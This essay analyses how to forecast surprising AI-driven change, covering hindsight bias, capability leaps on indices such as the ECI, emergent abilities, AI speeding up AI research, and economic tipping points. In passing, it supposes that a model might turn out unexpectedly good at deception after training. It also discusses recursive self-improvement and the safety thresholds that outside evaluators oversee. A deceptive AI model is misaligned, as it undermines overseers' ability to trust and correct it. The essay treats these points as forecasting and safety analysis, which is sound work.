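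The usual reply to Taleb is that somebody foresaw many of these shocks and other people ignored them. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. Five weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA gave President Bush a briefing entitled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", which mentioned hijackings. Taleb counts the attacks as a black swan. He argues that they could not have happened if the risk had been "reasonably conceivable" the day before, because the authorities would have put fighter planes in the air and locked bulletproof doors on the flight decks. That would follow only if officials acted on every risk they could conceive of, which they don't.

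However, it is easy to find a correct warning once we know what to look for. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in a passage that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff later quoted, observed that a signal whose meaning is clear after a disaster could have meant several things beforehand. Someone who predicts a crash every year will have predicted the crash of 1987. To judge a warning fairly, we need to know how many similar warnings were wrong and how probable the person thought the event was. Amalrik was right that the Soviet Union would not last, but his date was off by seven years and he expected a war with China to cause the collapse.

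A few lone warnings can refute the claim that nothing pointed to an event, but they don't show that informed people in general expected it. This difference affects how to prepare for the next event. If officials ignored a good warning, they need a better way to deal with warnings. If there was no good warning, they are better off following Taleb's advice to adjust to the existence of black swans rather than try to predict them.

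### Why forecasters must write their forecasts down

Taleb's third attribute resembles hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage came with four possible outcomes, including a British victory and a Gurka victory. One group read only the passage. For each of the other four groups, a final sentence presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

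In all 24 comparisons, which covered several events, the students who believed that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than the other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The estimated probability of a British victory, for example, rose from 33.8 per cent to 57.2 per cent, which reduces the surprise from 1.6 bits to 0.8. The effect on the odds was greatest for outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand, which matter most in a study of surprise.

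The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought had been important. Those who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who read of a Gurka victory gave this fact less weight. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

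Some of this adjustment could be reasonable. Learning that the Gurkas won teaches a person something about mountain warfare, and they might rightly think a similar victory more likely in future. Fischhoff acknowledged this possibility but thought people were mostly reading inevitability into the evidence.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. In the success, from 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. This count is weak evidence against the original, because it ignores how large and how careful the studies were. But the exact size of the bias is less certain than readers might assume from its fame.

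Another difficulty is that people tend to misremember what they expected. In a study by Fischhoff and Beyth, *I Knew It Would Happen*, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. When later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Warnings about this bias do not seem to help much. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people could not compensate for it even when experimenters briefed them on it and encouraged them to do so.

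These errors can have serious consequences for forecasters. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describes an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. He thinks that the court, knowing what had happened, overestimated what the group should have known. (An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.)

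We therefore can't rely on asking experts afterwards to find out whether a change was unexpected. They need to have recorded a forecast beforehand, with the date they made it, the exact event and its probability. A forecast about timing also needs a probability for each of several dates. The wording should be specific enough for a stranger to decide later whether the event happened. "AI will transform the law" is too vague, because almost any later state of the law would fit it.

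### Can anyone predict a super-disruptive change?

The definition seems paradoxical. If super-disruptive AI has to be unexpected, a good forecast of it would make it expected, so it would no longer be super-disruptive and the forecast would be wrong.

Philosophers have studied a similar puzzle for decades. A teacher announces that there will be a surprise exam next week. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would know it was coming. With Friday ruled out, they would know on Wednesday night that the exam must be on Thursday, so they rule out Thursday too. They rule out every other day in the same way. Then the teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and it surprises them.

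Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, found nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle but no consensus on its solution. In one of the analyses he describes, the students' argument works only if they take the announcement to mean that they will be unable to deduce the date *from this very announcement*. On that reading, the announcement contradicts itself. The teacher turns out to be right about a more modest claim, that the examination will catch the students off guard.

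The announcement removes part of the surprise, since the students now know there will be an examination. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can remain uncertain about the day. The announcement replaces "uninformed ignorance" with ignorance that they are aware of and can act on, for instance by revising every night.

A forecast of some super-disruptive change leaves even more unknown than the announcement of the examination does. The students know that the examination must take place by Friday, and their argument starts from that deadline. A forecast about AI may have no deadline, and even if it has one, the kind of change and its consequences may still be unknown on the last day.

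A forecaster can also expect a super-disruptive change without expecting any particular one. Suppose there are twenty possible changes of this kind, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of happening in the next decade. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, yet each would give 4.3 bits of surprise if it happened. In practice the changes would not be independent, and nobody has a complete list of them, so these figures are only illustrative.

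In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that many people in Eastern Europe before 1989 hid their dislike of their governments, so everybody, including the dissatisfied, underestimated how common that dislike was. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly. The theory explains why revolutions surprise people and predicts that they will keep doing so, but it doesn't predict when the next one will happen.

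A change that people foresee in outline can still surprise them in its details. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will take over most office work in a country by 2040 and, if that happens, a 5 per cent chance that managers will lose their jobs before clerks do. The probability of both is 4 per cent, which amounts to 4.6 bits of surprise. Only 0.3 of these come from the outline, and the other 4.3 come from the order of the job losses. A former intelligence officer similarly writes in The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* that AI will be disruptive "and we don't know how". He adds that it is easier to warn of what is possible than to forecast what is likely.

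Some forecasts would still be self-defeating. Nobody can coherently assign an 80 per cent probability to one exact change, with its date and consequences, and also expect to be surprised by it. An outsider could predict such a change and add that it will surprise the experts. But if the outsider convinces the experts that the change is coming, it will not surprise them, and that part of the prediction will be false.

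### Should a vast but expected change count?

Suppose AI replaces most paid work in a country over twenty years, and economists had forecast the pace, the order of the job losses and the effects on families fairly accurately. There is a good case for calling this change super-disruptive even though it was expected. People who lose their livelihoods gain little from an accurate forecast they may never have read. It also seems odd for the same upheaval to count as super-disruptive in a country with poor forecasters but not in one with good ones. The National Research Council committee wrote that the value of technology forecasting lies in its potential to minimise surprises. If a change must be unexpected to be super-disruptive, better forecasting would reduce the number of such changes even if AI changed society just as much.

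The case for excluding expected changes is that "transformative AI" already describes a vast change that is hard to reverse, whether or not anyone expected it. A separate term for unexpected changes is useful because people who don't see a change coming have not saved money, passed laws or trained for other work. Surprise can also increase the harm. Taleb argues that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have done less damage if people had expected it, because fewer would have lived on the coast and there would have been a warning system.

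The working definition follows the second view, but it requires a surprise in only one of kind, size, timing or consequences. Very few vast changes fail that test. If any wrong detail were enough, none would fail, because no forecast of a whole society's future gets everything right. A reasonable limit is to count a surprise only if people would have prepared differently had they known the truth. If a forecaster correctly predicted mass unemployment but got the name of the leading AI company wrong, that error would not count. Expecting the unemployment in 2050 when it came in 2035 would count, because a forty-year-old who knew the true date might have chosen another career.

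## Sudden leaps in what AI can do

Forecasters often predict AI by extending a trend, and they go badly wrong if the next system lands far above it. A leap of this kind is one route to super-disruptive change, because people may learn of a new capability only when a company starts selling it. (The other route, a cascade of small advances, needs no leap at all.)

Whether AI progress looks sudden depends heavily on the measure. During 2026, AI systems went from scoring almost zero on one well-known test to earning most of the marks, while a broader index of their abilities rose in a nearly straight line.

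### Measuring a leap

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of ordinary progress that arrive at once:

size in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ yearly rate of the trend

If the record score on a test has been rising by 2 points a year and would reach 50 this year at that rate, a system that scores 56 is three years ahead of the trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure of general AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it by combining scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025).

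OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 1.07 years after GPT-5, and it scored 167. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, the expected score for that date is 165.0. GPT-6 Astra was 2.0 points above that, which is about seven weeks of progress (2.0 ÷ 14 = 0.14 years). Epoch has also published a rate of about 15 points a year, which gives an expected score of 166.1 and puts the model about three weeks ahead. Rounding affects these estimates, since half a point is about two weeks of progress.

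Comparing Astra with Epoch's own trend line gives a similar result. This is a fairer test, because Epoch fitted the line to record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, without Astra. The line stood at 165.3 on the day of Astra's release, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was about six weeks ahead of the line and well inside the interval. A model would have had to be almost five months ahead to fall outside it, so a single score on this index can't reveal a smaller leap.

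The index does contain one larger jump. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced "reasoning models", which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature had been improving by about 6 points a year, and their trend stood at 134.3 when OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 that December. It scored 142.7, which was about 16 months ahead and above the top of the prediction interval. (Epoch drew this line later, using models up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had a slightly different one.)

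| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend value | Yearly rate | Size of discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 6.4 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 14.2 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 14.2 | 6 weeks |

The trend was steeper after the jump. Because the formula divides by the yearly rate, the 8.4 points that put o1 16 months ahead of the old trend would put a model only seven months ahead of the new one. A forecaster who cares about what AI can do, rather than how it compares with the trend, should look at the size of a jump in points as well as in years.

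Newer models have since overtaken Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That model and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then led the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's September line predicts a score of about 169 for early December, and a model would need to score above 175 to fall outside the interval. But Epoch switched the index to a different statistical method on 4 November, so the difference between an old score and a new one may partly reflect the change of method.

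### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs puzzles that people can solve but AI systems find hard. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where the system must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

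Those figures are comparable because they come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent, achieved on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference between the two scores reflects how testers ran the model, not how fast AI improved that year. OpenAI's announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the result a step-like rise in performance.

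How can the same model be a large step up on one test and only a few weeks ahead on the ECI? Part of the answer is that a test registers ability only over a limited range. Below that range every system scores about 0, and above it every system scores about 100. A simple way to describe this is a logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the system's general capability, *D* is the capability at which it would score 50 per cent, and *k* is how steeply the score rises around that point. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the 0.5 per cent, has an ECI of 155.0. If the curve passes through its result and Astra's, *k* is about 0.48 per ECI point, and a system would need to gain nine ECI points to go from 10 to 90 per cent. At the recent trend, that takes less than eight months, so steady progress in general capability could take AI systems through almost the whole range of a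 test in that time.

The curve is only rough. It predicts 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30 per cent, so something besides general capability affected the results. For example, companies may have trained some models on more tasks of this kind.

The discontinuity formula doesn't help much on such a new test, because two scores are too few to establish a trend and a straight line through them would soon pass 100 per cent. The best score rose by about 7.4 points a month between March and July. At that rate, it would be 40 per cent in early September, which would put Astra three months ahead.

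A test of research-level mathematics shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest tier, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, still a current model in early 2026, scored below 10 per cent. On the ECI, though, Fable 5 was half a point above the trend. Some of the improvement also came from Anthropic catching up. Opus 4.5 was about four points below the ECI trend at its release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already scored about 75 per cent on the same tier before Fable 5 appeared.

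High scores on these tests did not mean the models could do an employee's job well. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI has a short record, so some researchers have looked for leaps in older technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, did this to find out whether AI was likely to progress abruptly on the way to human-level abilities. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's method, which was to find technologies that might have caused a jump, collect data on some measure of performance, and count how many years of progress had happened at once.

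Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that AI Impacts had examined 37 trends by April 2020. Ten events had clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and another five had clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less clear jumps.

The ten largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per unit of weight, and the ship *Great Eastern* of 1858, measured by size. Some trends jumped repeatedly. AI Impacts found that the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at least seven times, and by more than a century's worth twice. Other trends were smooth, such as the energies that particle accelerators reached, where AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of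 progress even though physicists changed the design of the machines several times.

Forecasters can't use these counts to estimate how common jumps are. The group looked where people had claimed there were jumps, and it offered bounties to anyone who sent in a case. AI Impacts (2015) warned that it was not estimating the frequency of discontinuities in general, because it had not chosen trends arbitrarily. Dividing ten by 37 would exaggerate the chance of a century-sized jump in a trend picked at random. It would also be wrong because one trend can contain several jumps.

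A jump worth a century of progress is also easier to produce in a slow-moving field. If the largest ship grows by 1 per cent in a century, a ship twice as large counts as thousands of years of progress by this measure. AI, by contrast, is improving very fast. To be ten years ahead of the current ECI trend, a model would have to score about 140 points above it, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra was about 41 points.

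The size of a jump is also a poor guide to its effect on society. The *Great Eastern* failed commercially as a passenger ship. Penicillin, one of the most important drugs in history, caused no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Nuclear weapons both broke the trend and changed international politics, but no one could have told from the figures alone that penicillin and nuclear weapons were the two cases that mattered.

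### The argument over jumps

Google DeepMind has based part of its safety planning on the assumption that large jumps in AI capabilities are unlikely. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this approximate continuity. They expect no large jump in general capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The assumption lets them test safety methods on today's systems and correct mistakes before the next ones arrive. They concede that a single jump from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely cause a major problem they had not foreseen.

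Their plan depends on the assumption, so outsiders have reason to examine it closely. The best argument for it is that in a competitive field, where thousands of skilled people are looking for improvements and companies can make billions from finding one, somebody usually discovers a crude version of an idea before anybody discovers an excellent one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before an AI can do a job superbly, somebody will probably have built one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be using it.

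AI's gains in efficiency provide evidence for this. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, report that each year developers have needed about a third of the computation they needed the year before to reach the same performance. They attribute this mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Meanwhile, computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware by 2.5 times. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25, so they estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows roughly tenfold each year. Forecasters can extrapolate this sort of growth, even though it is extremely fast.

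Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, doubts that gradual inputs guarantee gradual results. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he asks what happens when a system can use its intelligence to improve its own intelligence. His main evidence is human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and natural selection had been working on both lineages for equally long. Yet only humans went on to farm, write and travel to the Moon. If a modest change in brains made that much difference, AI might also become far more capable after a modest change.

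He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement people make to an AI system lets the system find *k* more, each of which leads to another *k*, and so on. One human improvement then results in a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. If *k* is less than 1, this adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A small rise in *k*, from 0.99 to 1.01, would turn a process that needs constant human effort into one that runs by itself.

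Christiano responds to the evidence from evolution by arguing that natural selection favoured animals that had more surviving offspring, whether or not they were better at science or technology. Chimpanzees had therefore never been under pressure to develop technology, which left room for a large, easy improvement. AI companies, by contrast, are already working hard on the abilities that make money. The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve or test. For example, a company might discover that a model is unexpectedly good at deception only after training it.

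The chain reaction also doesn't have to produce a jump. As *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each improvement people make would lead to five times as much total progress, and they would notice this well before *k* reached 1. Improvements may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would lower *k* again. So the disagreement depends on how quickly *k* rises and how steeply the returns to research diminish, which we can't determine from evolution or the history of ships.

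The experience with o1 lies between the two positions. OpenAI changed how it trained and ran its models, which put it 16 months ahead of the old trend. A strict believer in smooth progress would not have predicted that. But the jump was far smaller than the one from a chimpanzee to a physicist, and rival companies released their own reasoning models within months.

### Emergent abilities

AI developers noticed another kind of suddenness around 2020, when they compared small language models with large ones. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every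 answer wrong, and adding computing power hardly helped until the model had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), when accuracy rose sharply.

This worried people who study AI safety. If arithmetic could appear without warning, so could the ability to design a pathogen.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the suddenness came from how researchers marked the answers. The arithmetic tests gave a mark only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many symbols separated the model's answer from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of marking, neither of which gave credit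 for a near miss. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by marking them harshly enough.

Suppose that a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, and that it has the same, independent chance of success at each step. If that chance is 50 per cent, the model completes the whole task about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 90 per cent it completes the task about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. The same progress therefore looks like a move from fair to good to very good when single steps are measured, but from useless to reliable when whole tasks are measured.

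Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility in their paper, so the two sides were closer than the word "mirage" suggests. Harsh marking is also often the kind that matters outside the laboratory. If a customer asks an AI system to book a trip, nine correct bookings out of ten are no use when the tenth is for the wrong city. The softer measure can show developers that a change is coming, but the change is still sudden for the customer.

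The arithmetic leaves out some features of real work. Steps are seldom independent, because a misunderstanding at the start can spoil all ten. A model that checks its work can recover from mistakes, which raises its overall success rate without making any single step more reliable.

### Predicting what a larger model will do

If a smooth trend lies behind a sudden leap, forecasters should be able to use the trend to predict the leap. The smoothest trend is in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls as a power law with the amount of computation used in training. The exponent is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most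 a ten-thousandth of the computation.

A forecaster must then use the loss to predict performance on a particular task, which is much less reliable. Small errors can compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will complete each step 97 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 99 per cent. For a task of ten steps, the predicted success rate is 74 per cent and the actual rate is 90 per cent. For a task of a hundred steps, the predicted rate is 5 per cent and the actual rate is 37 per cent.

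Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked how often such predictions work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined published data on how task performance changes with size and found a predictable pattern in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could produce a completely different pattern. The result is fairly discouraging, though it applies to individual tasks and not to averages over many.

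Another study from 2025, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, suggests that chance in training is part of the problem. Developers begin by setting a model's parameters at random. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in these starting values. On some tasks, a copy either learned the method or failed to, with few cases in between. Larger models were more likely to succeed, and that likelihood rose gradually with size. But a company that trains only one model at each size sees a failure followed by a success, which looks like a leap. Nobody can afford to train enough copies of the largest models to measure how likely they are to succeed.

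By 2026 many forecasters were relying on combined measures such as the ECI instead. Genewein and colleagues consider this "benchmark stitching" a sounder basis for extending trends, because new tests can replace those on which models have reached the maximum score. They also say that the laws relating computation to performance have predicted well over a limited range, although some simple versions have failed. Averaging many tests makes general capability easier to predict, but it hides the particular abilities that might surprise people. A forecaster who had known Astra's ECI score a year ahead would still not have known whether Astra could find security flaws in banking software.

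### When AI speeds up AI research

AI capability can also seem to leap even if every measurement lies on a smooth curve. AI companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If a better system speeds up this research, the next system arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, calls the end point recursive self-improvement, where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and might never do so.

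The mathematics depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, so its growth rate stays the same. If the growth rate also rises in proportion to *x*, growth is hyperbolic:

d*x*/d*t* = *r**x*², which gives *x* = *x*₀ ÷ (1 − *r**x*₀*t*)

If *x* starts at 1 and *r* is 0.25 a year, *x* reaches 1.33 after one year, 2 after two years, 4 after three years, and 16 nine months later. An exponential curve that started at the same rate would have reached only about 2.6 by then. The hyperbolic curve has no jumps, but a government that reviewed AI policy once a year would see little change at its first review and find the situation unrecognisable soon after its third.

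According to the formula, *x* becomes infinite after four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that real-world limits usually slow such growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. They don't know where those limits lie for AI research. They also think that AI may produce breakthroughs in one field after another, so that people experience a series of transformative changes rather than a single step when human-level AI arrives.

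The ECI already provides a mild example of a surprise without a jump. Epoch's line for models without reasoning rose by 6.4 points a year and would have reached about 145 by September 2026. Astra scored 22 points higher, which put it 3.4 years ahead of that line. Most of the gap built up gradually after 2024 because scores had begun to rise faster. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would have been as wrong as one who missed a three-year leap.

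### How much faster is it going?

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In September it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work counted as led by Claude.

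Neither figure measures how much faster research as a whole is moving. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56, of the original time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team would only double its speed, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. The extra code may also be less useful than the code engineers wrote when coding took longer.

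The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

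METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had replied with little thought and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

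The 1.9 estimate is uncertain for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on how analysts handle the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post on the report, different methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

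Anthropic's models may have improved faster than the field partly because the company was catching up. On Epoch's index, the score of its best public model rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 23 points a year, while the best score from any company was rising by 14 points a year. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field for a while, without any help from AI, by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. But catching up can't explain progress in unreleased models that were ahead of everything on the market.

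Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgment.

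Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such measures mislead people about AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than test questions, and the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His evidence doesn't directly contradict METR, since he used hardly any data from Anthropic and METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. But if progress on messy work is slower, the feedback from AI to AI research may be weaker than the index suggests, because much research is messy.

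The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI speeds up the company's own progress enough. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR was more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that its new model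 Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The public may also see a leap where a company's staff see steady progress. If a company finishes a better model every two months but releases only every third one, its customers see three small improvements as one large one. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and only people who could see those models could tell that progress was accelerating. As Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at its public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate.

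## Small advances that add up to a large social change

Even if AI improves smoothly, society may change abruptly, because people and firms seldom respond in proportion to every small improvement. An insurer has no reason to let AI process its claims while AI costs more than clerks, but it may hand over nearly all of them within months once AI costs less. A tipping point is a point past which a small further change has a much larger effect.

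Steady progress in AI can bring a society to a tipping point in several ways. AI may become cheap or reliable enough for a particular use to be profitable. It may take over the last step of a job that still needed a person. Or so many people may adopt it that the rest feel they have to adopt it too.

### When a use starts to pay

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year, because both hardware and software become more efficient. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

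Suppose processing an insurance claim now costs $100 with AI and $10 with a clerk. The price of AI falls to $25 after one year and $6.25 after two, so it drops below $10 after about 20 months. The insurer's best choice then changes from the clerk to AI, although nothing unusual happens to the technology that month.

An industry switches more abruptly when this break-even price varies less between firms. The falling price takes about five years to pass every firm's break-even price if they range from $100 down to 10 cents, but only three and a half months if they all lie between $8 and $12. A forecaster who knew the price trend exactly could therefore still be wrong about how fast the industry would switch.

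Genewein and colleagues think that today's AI abilities, once cheap enough, could change job markets, education and politics as mechanical industrialisation did, even without further breakthroughs. But they add that costs might fall more slowly because more advanced systems may need much more computation, and because in contests such as cyber-defence each side may have to buy the strongest model available instead of last year's cheap one.

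Reliability can have a similar threshold. Suppose AI saves the insurer $10 on each claim, but each mistake costs $500. The insurer gains on average only if AI gets more than 98 per cent of claims right. At 97 per cent it loses $5 per claim, and at 99 per cent it gains $5. An earlier improvement from 90 to 97 per cent would not have changed its decision. In practice the insurer would probably start with small claims, where mistakes cost less, which would spread the change over a longer period.

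### The last human step

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour, and AI takes over one step every year. In the first year the human time per job falls from ten hours to nine, so a worker can finish 11 per cent more jobs. In the ninth year it falls from two hours to one, and the worker's output doubles. In the tenth year it falls to zero, and the employer no longer needs the worker, even though the technology advanced by the same amount that year as in every other.

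For most of that time, the workers may do well. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until people have none left. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, plausibly because people who lose their old tasks compete for the few that remain. Years of rising wages therefore would not prove that AI will keep helping workers.

The tasks that still need people attract the most effort to automate them. Genewein and colleagues expect such tasks to become economic bottlenecks. For example, if AI writes a software team's code almost instantly, the team's other work limits how fast it can finish a project, so the employer has a strong reason to automate that work too.

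When earlier machines destroyed many tasks, people found new ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not happen with AI, because those machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to decide what to do with the results. AI may be able to make those decisions too, and to learn the new tasks as they appear. Nobody has yet observed an economy in which this has happened. People will also keep doing some last steps for reasons unrelated to AI's capability, for example because the law requires a human judge. A parliament could end that requirement in a single vote, long after AI became able to do the work.

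### Copying and competing

A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI improves, and expect governments to feel it too, since a state that relies on people for defence could fall behind one that relies on AI. Firms also have little reason to train people for a task they expect AI to take over soon, even if AI can't do it yet. A few years later, they may need AI because they have no trained people.

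In all these cases, what one person or firm does depends on how many others have already done it. The classic model of such choices comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, which is less risky to join when many others already have.

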